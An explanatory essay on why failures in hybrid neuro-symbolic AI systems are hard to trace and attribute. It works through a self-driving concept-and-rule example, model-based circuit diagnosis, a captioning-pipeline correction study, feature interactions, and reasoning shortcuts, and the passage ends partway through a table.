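# Tracing failures in hybrid neuro-symbolic systems: why causes are hard to attribute and risks can compound

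## What is a hybrid neuro-symbolic system, and what does it mean to trace its failures?

A neuro-symbolic system is an AI system whose output depends on at least one learned component and at least one symbolic component. A learned component, such as an image classifier or a language model, is fitted to data. A symbolic component, such as a logic solver, planner, rule base or database query, manipulates explicit symbols by stated rules. "Hybrid" usually means that the learned and symbolic components are separate pieces of software connected by an interface.

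Researchers combine neural networks with symbolic programs because their strengths differ. The networks can handle raw input such as camera images, which nobody knows how to describe fully in rules, while the programs draw conclusions that follow strictly from their input. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, pairs a language model that suggests constructions with a deduction engine that tries to complete the proof. Ordinary commercial software is often built this way too. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) describes industrial products in which networks handle perception and hand-written "glue code" turns their predictions into behaviour.

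Advocates recommend these systems partly because people can inspect the steps between input and output. If that is right, an engineer should be able to trace a bad output back to its cause. How far this is true depends on how the neural and symbolic parts are joined.

### One image, from pixels to action

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a driving problem simplified from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images. A network looks at an image and predicts two concepts, that is, named intermediate symbols: "pedestrian" and "red light". A rule requires the car to stop if either is present. (Their version also has a "green light" concept, which the rule ignores.)

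The camera delivers a grid of pixel values. The network, which in this role goes by the name of concept extractor, turns the grid into probabilities: 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.9 for a red light. The inference layer, the symbolic component that derives an output from the concepts and the rules, then considers the four possible situations:

- pedestrian and red light: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- red light only: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
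- pedestrian only: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- neither: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The rule requires a stop in every situation except "neither", so the probability of "stop" is 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.92, or more quickly 1 − 0.8 × 0.1. Finally, the system compares 0.92 with a threshold, say 0.5, and the car brakes. With more concepts and rules, the system still adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that agree with a given action under the rules.

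Multiplying the probabilities treats the two concepts as independent. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) stress that this assumption is the modeller's choice, not a requirement of the field. It hardly matters for this image, because the probability that at least one concept is present must lie between 0.9 and 1 however the two are related. It matters a good deal for an image scored 0.4 and 0.4. Independence gives 0.64, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, so the assumption can determine whether the image passes a threshold of 0.5.

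### Three ways of joining the parts

The design above, in which a network feeds rules, is the easiest to inspect. DeepProbLog, a programming language that attaches neural networks to probabilistic logic, is probably its best-known form. While such a system runs, an engineer can read the concept probabilities, the rule, and each term of the sum, but cannot see why the network produced 0.9. The inference layer also guarantees that an action that contradicts the rule, given the concepts, receives probability zero. Records differ even among systems of this design. Logic Tensor Networks, a related method, first select the most probable concept values and then pick the action that best satisfies the rule, so their record for this image would show "red light, no pedestrian, stop" but not the figure 0.92.

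Engineers can instead build the rules into the network's training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In Semantic Loss, as Marconato and colleagues describe it for such predictors, the network outputs both the concepts and the action. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the total probability the network gives to concept combinations that agree with the correct action. If the correct action for the image is "stop", the penalty is −ln 0.92, about 0.08; if it were "go", the penalty would be −ln 0.08, about 2.5. Engineers multiply the penalty by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary prediction error.

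After training, the network computes the action directly, without the rule, and nothing prevents it from outputting "red light: 0.9" together with "go". An engineer can still read both outputs and notice the conflict, but no derivation connects them. Consistency is guaranteed only if the penalty reached exactly zero in training, and even then it may not hold for new images. It is debatable whether this counts as a hybrid, since the rules affect the output only through the weights they helped shape.

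When a hybrid system uses a language model, the symbolic part is usually an external tool. The model reads a request and writes something a symbolic program can run, such as a database query, a planning problem or code. The program returns a result, and the model continues, perhaps with another call. In the car, a language model might receive a description of the scene, write down the fact "red light", ask a logic solver whether the car must stop, and turn the solver's "yes" into a braking command. An engineer can inspect the text of every call, the solver's steps and the value it returned, which is why Chiatti and colleagues regard these interfaces as an improvement over a language model alone. But these records do not show why the model wrote this query and omitted "pedestrian". The model also does not have to follow the result it receives. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey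 on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that a language model can ignore or contradict documents it has retrieved.

Specialists disagree over how much of this to call neuro-symbolic. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, a manuscript covering work up to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count tool calling as neuro-symbolic only when the model produces a typed, machine-readable object that explicit operators execute or check. This definition includes a model that writes a query for a solver but excludes one that pastes a web page into its own prompt. The boundary affects claims about how well these systems can be audited, because a proof checker leaves a much more exact record than a page of retrieved text.

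### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault in dependable computing. A failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside the system, such as the car driving through a red light. An error is the wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, such as a probability of 0.1 that the light is red when it plainly is. A fault is the defect behind the error, or more precisely its "adjudged or hypothesized cause", so someone has to judge what counts as the fault.

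Many errors never become failures. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road in the image above. The network's 0.2 is then an error, but the car still stops because of the red light, so an outside observer would not notice a problem. A fault can also lie dormant. For example, a missing rule about red lights does no harm on a road that has none.

In the opposite case, the light is red, nobody is in the road, and the car wrongly goes. At least five different faults could produce that result. The normal threshold is 0.5.

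| Where the fault lies | What happened | Pedestrian, red light | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Glare washes out the lamp in the image | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 |
| Network | The lamp is clear in the image but the network scores it low | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Threshold | An engineer set it to 0.95 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Missing rule | Nobody entered "stop for red lights" | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2 |
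| Wrong rule | The rule has "and" where it needs "or" | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

The car goes in all five cases. The camera fault and the network fault produce the same numbers from the concepts onwards, so an engineer can't tell them apart from the inference layer's record and has to look at the stored image, if the system stored one. In the last three cases, the record shows a correct 0.9 for the red light, which rules out the network as the cause, at least for that concept.

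When a rule is missing, the inference layer does exactly what its rule base requires, and the defect is that somebody failed to write the rule down. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by recognizing that a system can fail either because it departs from its specification (the statement of which outputs are correct) or because the specification did not describe the intended function. The problem is worse when the concept is missing as well. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the system has no symbol for trees, every value in its record can be correct and the car will still drive into the tree.

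### Detection, localisation and attribution

It helps to treat tracing a failure as three separate tasks, because a system may support one well and another badly.

Detection means establishing that a failure occurred. In a test, an engineer compares "go" with the correct answer for the image. On the road, the correct answer is usually unavailable, and a record of 0.28 followed by "go" is internally consistent. Exposing the mistake therefore requires outside evidence, perhaps the traffic light's timing log or a cyclist's frightened reaction.

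Localisation means finding the component and the step at which an error first appeared. The engineer follows the execution trace, a record of which components ran, in what order, with what inputs and outputs, and compares each value with the specification of the component that produced it. This is easy for the inference layer, because anyone can recalculate that inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 and the correct rule must give 0.28. It is harder for the network. Nobody has specified what probability a good network should give when a lorry half hides the lamp, and people may reasonably disagree about whether 0.5 is an error.

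Attribution means saying which components caused the failure and how much each contributed. Suppose the network gives that half-hidden red light 0.5, and an engineer has set the threshold to 0.7. The probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the car goes. Either raising the network's score to 0.9 or restoring the threshold to 0.5 would have stopped the car. If 0.5 counts as an error, localisation identifies the network because it ran first, but this doesn't determine how much of the blame belongs to whoever chose the threshold.

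### Why advocates expect hybrids to be easier to audit

A single network that maps images straight to "stop" or "go" offers none of the intermediate values in the table. Tools such as LIME and SHAP can explain one of its predictions afterward by fitting a simpler model around that prediction, but the simpler model may not match what the network computed. In a hybrid with an explicit inference layer, the recorded reasoning steps are the ones the system used to reach its answer. Marra and colleagues conclude that these models are typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning stays manageable in size and that the symbols mean the same thing in the learned and symbolic parts. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) similarly describes proof steps as checkpoints within a single run that an auditor can compare with what should be there.

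*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from CLEVR, a test made up of questions about pictures of simple solid objects. A large pretrained model extracted a list of the objects, a program reasoned over the list, and the system wrongly answered "rubber". The list showed that the model had mistaken the material of a green cylinder, which was enough to explain the wrong answer. If the same model had answered directly, there would have been no list to read, and any explanation it wrote might not have reflected how it reached the answer. Localisation worked as intended here, but this was one chosen example with a known correct answer and very few places where the error could have occurred.

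People can also correct explicit concepts by hand. Guo and colleagues describe bird classifiers in which an auditor can fix a wrongly predicted wing colour and rerun the classification. Likewise, in the car, setting "red light" to 1 raises the probability of "stop" to 1. An engineer who does this after a wrong "go" runs a counterfactual test by changing one component's output, rerunning the rest, and checking whether the failure disappears.

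Guo and colleagues go further than most in claiming that any error in a pipeline where a network feeds rules can be traced "definitively" either to perception or to a symbolic rule. They rate the traceability of this family of architectures "high" and that of networks with logic in the training loss "medium". These ratings are their own judgement and are not based on a common experiment, and the journal's page lists the manuscript as still under review. Their two categories also don't easily cover the cases in the table. The camera could count as perception and the threshold as a rule, but the fallen tree is hard to place under either, because the system detected no wrong concept and applied no wrong rule.

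### Why sceptics doubt it

Much of the doubt comes from researchers within the field. The explicit record starts only after the network has produced its symbols, and Marra and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be faithful to the symbolic computation without explaining how the network arrived at those symbols. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, is an extreme case. A proof checker verifies its output, so the finished proof can be trusted, but Chiatti and colleagues observe that the system cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma.

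The names of the concepts may also mislead. Engineers often train these networks on the final action alone, because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive. A network can then learn to output "red light" for pedestrians and still brake correctly every time, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues count interpretability as a benefit of neuro-symbolic predictors only if the concepts have their intended meaning.

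For language models with tools, *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) divides an audit into three questions: why the system carried out an activity at that point, what evidence the model weighed, and whether the result met the formal constraints. An auditor can answer the first from the process rules and the third from a validation record. For the second, the auditor has to rely on the model's written rationale, which is reconstructed afterwards and may not match the computation. The paper also cites a 2025 review by Colelough and Regli that found explainability in only 28% of neuro-symbolic publications, although the field often advertises it.

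Extracting rules from a trained network may not close the gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such rules often approximate the network's decisions without describing the computation behind them. An auditor who reads the rules may therefore not learn how the network reached its decisions.

A broader objection concerns the connections between components. Chiatti and colleagues, who advocate hybrid systems, report that when companies combine separately optimised modules, errors spread from one module to another and nobody can guarantee how the whole system will behave. Marra and colleagues say it is an open problem to determine when guarantees about individual components extend to the complete system. Guo and colleagues, though confident about pipelines, describe attributing outcomes across several interacting agents as unsolved.

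Some people outside the field reject the premise. In an undated forum thread, *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, one commenter says that nobody knows of a neuro-symbolic architecture "meaningfully safer" than deep learning, and endorses an essay arguing that deep networks are no less interpretable than logic. The thread offers no experiment, and the person who started it pointed out that critics of the essay had brought up concrete examples. The thread is weak evidence, but research on auditability still has to address the doubt it expresses about whether readable symbols help anyone find out what went wrong when the hard part of the processing happened before the symbols appeared.

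Researchers could measure this. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic explanation methods for deep learning, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) ask researchers to report how faithful their explanations are as well as how accurate their models are, and to run studies with users or auditors when the stakes are high. They list verifying machine-written rationales as one of the open problems.

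## Why can one failure have several explanations?

In the traffic-light example, a camera fault and a network fault left the same record from the concepts onwards, so the engineer needed the stored image to tell them apart. The same kind of ambiguity occurs in digital circuits, where every part has an exact specification, so it does not arise only because the network's scores are hard to explain. Circuits are a good place to start because an engineer can work out exactly how many explanations a failure has and which measurement would reduce that number.

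The theory is called model-based diagnosis, and two 1987 papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* set it out. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives the logical definitions. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presents a program that finds the possible explanations and then chooses what to measure next. Both papers use the same small circuit as an example.

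### Four explanations for one wrong number

The circuit has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives a 2 and a 3 and should output 6. Their outputs are X, Y and Z, respectively. A1 adds X and Y, and A2 adds Y and Z, so M2 feeds both adders. Each adder should output 12, but an engineer measures 10 from A1 and 12 from A2.

Reiter calls a set of components a conflict set if the observations contradict the assumption that all of them work. M1, M2 and A1 form a conflict set because A1 would output 6 + 6 = 12 if all three worked, but its actual output was different. At least one of the three is therefore faulty.

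A second conflict set depends on the output that looks right. If M1 and A1 work, X is 6, and Y must be 4 because A1 gives 10. If M3 also works, Z is 6, and a working A2 would give 4 + 6 = 10. But A2 gives 12, so M1, M3, A1 and A2 cannot all be working.

Reiter defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would be consistent with everything observed, provided that all the other components work. "Minimal" means that no component can be dropped from the set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set.

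A1 and M1 appear in both conflict sets, so each of them is a diagnosis alone. M2 appears only in the first and needs a partner from the second, which can be M3 or A2. That makes four diagnoses, and each implies different values inside the circuit:

| Faulty components | X | Y | Z | How the outputs 10 and 12 arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 and 6 + 6 = 12 |
| A1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 |
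| M2 and M3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 + 4 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12 |
| M2 and A2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10, but A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 |

Reiter's procedure finds these diagnoses by growing a tree. It starts from one conflict set, say M1, M2 and A1, and opens a branch for each member. On each branch, it uses a theorem prover to check whether the observations still contradict the assumption that all the remaining components work. There is no contradiction on the M1 and A1 branches, so each ends with a diagnosis. On the M2 branch, the prover returns the second conflict set, and the tree divides again. The procedure finds single faults first because it finishes each level of the tree before starting the next. No program can always decide whether a contradiction exists for descriptions in unrestricted first-order logic, but a program can for circuits like this one.

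Requiring explanations to be minimal rules out many that fit the evidence. Each of the five components is either working or faulty, which makes 32 combinations, and the two readings exclude only five of them. A faulty component might output anything, including the right value, so adding another suspect to a valid explanation never creates a contradiction. An engineer who prefers the smaller explanations is assuming that few components failed at once.

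### What another measurement would settle

The most useful next step is to measure X, which would be 4 if M1 is faulty and 6 if A1 is faulty. If X is 4, M1 is certainly faulty, and that fault alone explains all the observations. If X is 6, the other three explanations remain. Measuring Y then distinguishes a faulty A1 from the two pairs, and measuring Z distinguishes the pairs from each other.

De Kleer and Williams assume that each component fails independently with a probability of 1%, which makes any particular single fault about 99 times as likely as any particular pair. After the two output readings, a fault in M1 alone and a fault in A1 alone each have a probability of 0.478. Their program then selects X as the next point to measure, because that reading should leave the least uncertainty on average.

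In one of their cases, the true fault is the pair M2 and A2. When X is measured as 6, the probability that A1 alone is faulty rises to 0.942. They suggest that a diagnosis can stop when an explanation passes a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one where mistakes are more serious. An engineer who stopped at 0.9 would have replaced A1, a working adder. After the next reading, Y = 4, M2 must be faulty along with at least one other component. After Z = 6, the probability of the correct pair is 0.970.

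This pair was hard to find because the two faults cancel. M2's output is 2 too low and A2 adds 2 too much, so A2's output looks correct. If the engineer repairs A2 but not M2, A2 will correctly add 4 and 6 and output 10, and the circuit will have two wrong outputs instead of one. This is a non-monotonic error, in which correcting one component makes the whole system's output worse. As this circuit shows, it can happen without any machine learning.

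A measurement can also replace the old explanations with new ones. In Reiter's example, suppose the engineer measured Y and found 5, which none of the four diagnoses predicts. That reading would rule out all four and leave four triple faults instead, each consisting of M2, either M1 or A1, and either M3 or A2. Measurements are certain to shorten the list only if the engineer assumes a single fault.

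The method also requires that measuring not disturb the device, that components not fail intermittently, and that the engineer have a complete list of the things that could fail. A circuit on a bench meets these conditions better than most systems do. But Reiter concedes that his theory can't deal with bridge faults, in which current flows between two wires that should not touch, because the accidental connection is not on the list of components.

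### Taking the specifications away

In this method, the engineer uses an adder's specification to predict a value and to judge whether the actual output was wrong. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) compare two programs in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* to show what happens without a specification.

The first system computes taxes. One component calculates taxable income, another uses that figure to calculate deductions, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong, the engineer checks the income figure first. If that figure is also wrong, and the deductions component handled it correctly, only the income component caused the error. The engineer can rule out components one at a time because each output is either right or wrong for its input.

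The second program writes captions for photographs. It also has three components, but all of them are learned, so it isn't neuro-symbolic:

- The detector looks at the image and lists words for what it contains, each with a score, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
- The language model, a much simpler statistical model than today's systems of that name, turns the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the image.
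- The reranker compares the sentences with the image and picks the best.

Kästner and colleagues point out that people use machine learning to caption photographs because nobody can write down which caption is correct for each one. Judges differ about what makes a caption good. Even when a prediction has a right answer, a single mistake doesn't count as a bug the way it would in the tax program. Engineers judge a model by how often it is right, and the accuracy they will accept depends on the task. They may be pleased with 30% on a very hard problem but consider 99% only fair on another.

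Model-based diagnosis is then hard to apply, because a conflict set requires statements like "if M1 works, X is 6". A detector that its makers describe as 95% accurate can work as described and still list an object that is not in the photograph. No contradiction arises, so by Reiter's definition the diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that nothing is faulty. If the engineer instead counted a detector as working only when it is always right, every detector ever built would be faulty, and calling one faulty would no longer help the engineer choose between repairs.

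*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) reports what has become a standard example, in which this program captioned a photograph of a cake "A blender sitting on top of a cake". There was no blender, but the detector had listed one with a score of only 0.57. The language model built an odd sentence around it, which Kästner and colleagues note ranked only 108th among its 500 suggestions. The reranker chose that sentence despite the low score for "blender". A better result from any of the three components might have kept the blender out of the caption.

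Like the circuit, the captioning program has three single-fault explanations for one bad output. The circuit was ambiguous because nobody had measured X, Y and Z, and measuring them resolved the ambiguity. The captioning program's intermediate values are already recorded, but there is no standard for deciding whether 0.57 was too high or whether the reranker should have made up for it. Nushi and colleagues call this problem entanglement. A component's quality depends on the input it gets from earlier components, and the boundaries between their responsibilities are unclear, so an engineer cannot judge one component apart from the others.

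Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most ordinary software also has only informal specifications, or none in writing. Programmers can still assign blame because they can work out a specification when a dispute arises. With a learned component, they often can't work one out, even after long discussion.

Two recent benchmarks deal with the missing standard in different ways. Both cover groups of language-model agents that work on a task together. Many of these groups call tools, but they need not contain a symbolic component. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators experienced in debugging such systems divided up the failed runs and named one responsible agent and one decisive step for each. They also recorded how sure they were, and a label became final only when all three agreed on it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the disagreements,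 separating the steps that every annotator marked as failures from those that only some did. It argues that annotators can reasonably disagree if they have different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Agreed labels are convenient for scoring automated tools that locate faults, but requiring agreement hides how many of the failures had more than one defensible cause.

### Correcting one component at a time

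If nobody can say which component was wrong, an engineer can still ask which correction would help. Nushi and colleagues did this for the captioning program on 1,000 images. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to rate each caption from 1 to 5. They counted a caption as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5, and 57.8% met that standard.

Next the workers corrected the components' outputs by hand. They added and removed objects and activities in the detector's word list. They marked clumsy or nonsensical sentences from the language model, and the researchers deleted them. They also did the reranker's job by choosing the best captions from its top ten. After each correction, the rest of the program ran again with the new values, and workers rated the result. The researchers repeated this counterfactual test across a thousand images, and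 the most expensive version, with every correction, cost $1,850.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The program's designers had expected that correcting the detector would help more than correcting the reranker, but correcting the reranker helped more. They could hardly have discovered this by reading individual records.

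The gains are not a reliable ranking of how bad each component was, because they depend heavily on what each correction could do. The reranker runs last, so a person replacing it chooses among finished captions and can make up for any earlier mistake that left at least one good caption on the list. The correction to the language model was much weaker. Workers could remove its bad sentences but could not write better ones, so the gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence of what a better language model would achieve. Nushi and colleagues conclude that weaknesses in the language model limited the benefit of improving the detector. For one picture, the word list included "horse" before and after correction, but none of the 500 sentences described the scene, because the language model scored such a scene as unlikely.

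Correcting the reranker also has a limit, because for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no fitting caption among the top ten. Choosing better from those lists could therefore succeed for at most 80.8% of images, whereas the complete set of corrections reached 86.9%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different rating tasks, but it suggests that the earlier corrections put good captions on lists that previously had none.

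The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, but this doesn't show that the components hardly interact or that it is safe to work on them separately. For example, a system with two components might produce 200 bad captions. For 100 of them, correcting either component is enough, and the other 100 need both corrected. Correcting only the first component repairs 100 captions, and correcting only the second repairs the same 100, so the separate gains add up to 200. Correcting both also repairs 200. The totals match even though, for every caption, the effect of correcting one component depends on whether the other is corrected. Nushi and colleagues' averages could hide many such interactions, and their individual cases show that some occurred.

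### Corrections that make the output worse

The clearest of these cases is a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector listed "teddy", "computer", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses", and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer in the picture. The corrected list left out "computer" and gave each of the other words a score of 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear on top of a keyboard, but there was no person in the picture either.

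Nushi and colleagues explain that a teddy bear in glasses was an unlikely combination for the language model, which added a person to wear the glasses and so made the sentence more usual. Kästner and colleagues give a similar explanation, and suggest that raising the score for "glasses" from 0.63 to 1.0 caused the word to appear in the sentence. But they admit that the failure is hard to explain causally.

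The same thing may have happened on a larger scale. When workers corrected only the activities, meaning the verbs on the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects gave 69.1%, compared with 68.0% for correcting both. These differences, of seven and eleven captions in a thousand, could be due to chance, but the detailed ratings make the explanation more believable. With corrected activities, the accuracy score barely moved, from 3.67 to 3.68 out of 5, while the language score fell from 4.51 to 4.43 and the share of captions that made sense fell from 95.7% to 94.0%. Even with the right verbs, the language model produced phrases like "A woman holding an office".

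*Fixes That Fail* (2021) calls it a "self-defeating improvement" when a better model makes the system around it worse, and attributes this to entanglement. It compares what happens to the downstream component to domain shift, in which a model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Domain shift may also apply to the teddy bear case, since a list in which every score is exactly 1.0 is probably unlike anything the real detector produces. A component tuned to the usual mistakes of the one before it can have the same problem when those mistakes stop.

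This undermines the most natural test for tracing a failure, which is to correct a component, rerun the system, and see whether the failure disappears. If it does, the correction was enough for this input. If the output stays bad or gets worse, the component may still have been wrong, just as the detector was wrong about the computer. In the circuit, the engineer who repaired A2 and got two bad outputs could at least check that A2 now added correctly and go on to M2. In the captioning program, it isn't obvious what to check next. It's unclear whether the language model was at fault for putting a person in the sentence, since people are usually the ones who wear glasses.

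### Components that fail only together

Better specifications would remove some of this trouble, but software engineers have known since the early 1990s that they don't remove all of it. Telephone companies were then adding services such as call forwarding and call waiting, which each worked when tested alone. When a call reached a busy line, call forwarding was supposed to send it elsewhere and call waiting was supposed to announce it to the person already talking, but neither specification defined which should take priority. Engineers use the term "feature interaction" for behaviour that nobody planned and that appears when separately developed components are combined.

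Kästner and colleagues give an example from WordPress, a program for running blogs. One plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces the characters ":]" with a smiling face. If the second runs first, it converts the end of the weather tag, and the reader sees "[:weather" followed by a smiling face. Each plugin did what its author intended. A model-based diagnosis would find nothing wrong, because the text matches what the two specifications produce when applied in that order. It is a failure only when compared with what the blogger wanted, which neither specification mentions.

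No plugin's author can think through every possible combination of plugins, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of plugins. A problem with their order can therefore be easy to miss beforehand, even if it seems obvious afterwards. Engineers often check components in pairs instead, but even that is a lot of work in a large system. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, contained 18 learned models in a version that researchers described in 2020, which makes 153 pairs.

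Components can also interact through the physical world. In a house with automatic heating, a ceiling fan and motorised windows, the fan may carry warm air to a window that another controller has just opened, even though the controllers exchange no messages. An engineer would need the layout of the rooms, a model of the airflow and the behaviour of all the other devices to specify in advance how each device affects the temperature.

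Rule bases can have the same problem. Suppose one engineer gives the car the rule "stop at a red light" and another adds "never stop on a level crossing". Both rules are sensible, but they contradict each other at a junction with a red light just beyond the tracks. The problem is that nobody has decided which rule takes priority, so there is no faulty rule to find.

### What carries over to hybrids

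A hybrid whose network feeds an inference layer shares features with both the circuit and the captioning program. The inference layer resembles an adder because its output is either right or wrong for the input it received. Kästner and colleagues similarly remark in passing that deductive techniques from symbolic AI often combine well because their behaviour follows from stated rules.

The concepts also let the engineer see the system's intermediate results without extra work. Suppose the car stops on an empty road with a green light. From that alone, there are three single-fault explanations: the network detected a pedestrian, it detected a red light, or the inference layer went wrong. A record with "red light: 0.9" and "pedestrian: 0.02" shows that the second is right, much as measuring X, Y and Z distinguishes between explanations in the circuit. Readable concepts should also make many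 hybrids suitable for Nushi and colleagues' method, which requires separate components whose inputs and outputs people can read and correct. They considered applying it to a system that answers questions from a knowledge base and web search, which is closer to a hybrid than the captioning program is. They judged this feasible but didn't run the experiment.

The captioning problem returns in the network's own output. Suppose the road is empty again and the network gives 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.4 for a red light. Neither concept reaches 0.5, so an engineer checking them one at a time would say the network got both right. The rule is correct, and the inference layer correctly calculates 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops unnecessarily. Lowering either value to 0.1 would have prevented the stop, because 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. A threshold of 0.7 would also have prevented it, and dropping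 the assumption that the two concepts are independent might have. The failure therefore has four possible repairs, even though every number is on record.

A precise inference layer doesn't protect a hybrid from non-monotonic errors either. The car in the earlier example had no concept for a fallen tree. Suppose its network tends to mistake a trunk lying across the road for a person and gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.8, so the car stops. An engineer notices the mislabelled trunks in the records and retrains the network until it gives them 0.05. The network is now better by any test of the "pedestrian" concept, but the car no longer stops for fallen trees. As with M2 and A2, one defect had been hiding another, in this case a missing rule.

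Hybrids add a difficulty that the circuit and the captioning program did not have. De Kleer and Williams distinguish troubleshooting, where people trust the description of a device and look for broken parts, from science, where people trust the observations and look for mistakes in the description. The engineer with the circuit is clearly troubleshooting. But the rules in a hybrid are both part of the machine and the closest thing the engineer has to a description of how it should behave. When the car does something unexpected, the engineer has to consider both that the network may have misread the scene and that the rules may describe the traffic code badly.

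The 1987 theory can cover some of this, because De Kleer and Williams allow a "constituent" of a system to be a step in a logical inference as well as a physical part. An engineer can therefore list every rule as a suspect alongside the network. If the record shows a red light at 0.9 and the rule has "and" where it needs "or", this kind of diagnosis will point to the rule. The engineer also needs an independent statement that the car should have stopped, because the rule base can't be used as evidence about itself. The method can't identify the missing rule about trees, just as it can't identify an accidental contact between two wires, because neither is on the list of suspects.

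Even a full list of possible causes sometimes doesn't settle which component failed, because nobody specified which part of the decision belongs to the concept and which to the rule. For example, the car might brake hard for a woman waiting on the pavement because the network labels her a pedestrian, which she is, and the rule requires a stop for pedestrians. Engineers could retrain the network so that "pedestrian" means a person in the road, or they could leave the network alone and add a condition about position to the rule. Either change would fix this failure, but the first implies that the network was at fault and the second that the rule was. To choose between them, the engineers first have to agree on what "pedestrian" was supposed to mean.

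## How can a system answer correctly for the wrong recorded reasons?

Even if the engineers agree that "pedestrian" means a person in the road, training the network only on images labelled with the correct action does not guarantee that it will use the word that way. As long as the car brakes when it should, the training does not correct the network for misusing the word.

The result can be a reasoning shortcut, in which the system assigns the wrong meanings to concepts but still produces correct outputs under the rules. A shortcut is a consistent misuse of a word, such as "red light" for pedestrians, whereas the network errors in the earlier examples were mistakes about single images. The accuracy of the system's actions does not reveal the shortcut. Marconato and colleagues date the first observations to 2018, but researchers only worked out the theory from 2023 onwards.

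### Why correct actions do not settle the meanings

For example, an image might show a pedestrian and no red light, and have the label "stop". A network that reads the scene correctly assigns 1 to "pedestrian" and 0 to "red light". A network that has swapped the two names assigns 0 to "pedestrian" and 1 to "red light". Both networks give "stop" a probability of 1, so the training penalty, −ln 1, is 0 for both, and nothing in the training favours either one.

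Marconato and colleagues give the general result, known as non-identifiability. A concept vector is one complete set of concept values, such as "pedestrian, no red light". Let f* be the concept extractor that reads every image correctly, and let β be the inference layer, which turns a concept vector into an action. Another extractor f gets the best possible training score exactly when β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every image x that can occur.

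Now suppose that β gives the same action for two different concept vectors, c and c′. Consider a new extractor that matches f* except that it outputs c′ for every image where f* outputs c. The new extractor is wrong about the concepts in those images, but it always leads to the same action as f*, so the two get equal scores even on unlimited, perfectly labelled data.

The proof assumes that the true concepts determine the action and that the network can represent any assignment of concepts to images. Real networks are less flexible and probably learn some assignments more easily than others. A perfect score for actions doesn't guarantee correct concepts, but training won't necessarily produce wrong ones.

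Whether a correct answer requires correct concepts depends largely on the rule. Marconato and colleagues compare two tasks that use the same pair of yes-or-no concepts. In one, the answer is twice the first concept plus the second, which gives a different number from 0 to 3 for each of the four concept vectors. A network that always gets this number right must have both concepts right. In the other, the answer is "yes" if at least one concept is present, as in the driving rule. Three of the four vectors lead to that answer, so a network can mistake one for another and still answer correctly.

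### Counting the wrong meanings

For the driving rule, we can work out the amount of room exactly if we assume that all four combinations of pedestrian and red light occur in training and that the network can learn any mapping from true situations to recorded ones.

| True situation | Correct action | What the network can record without changing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
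| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |

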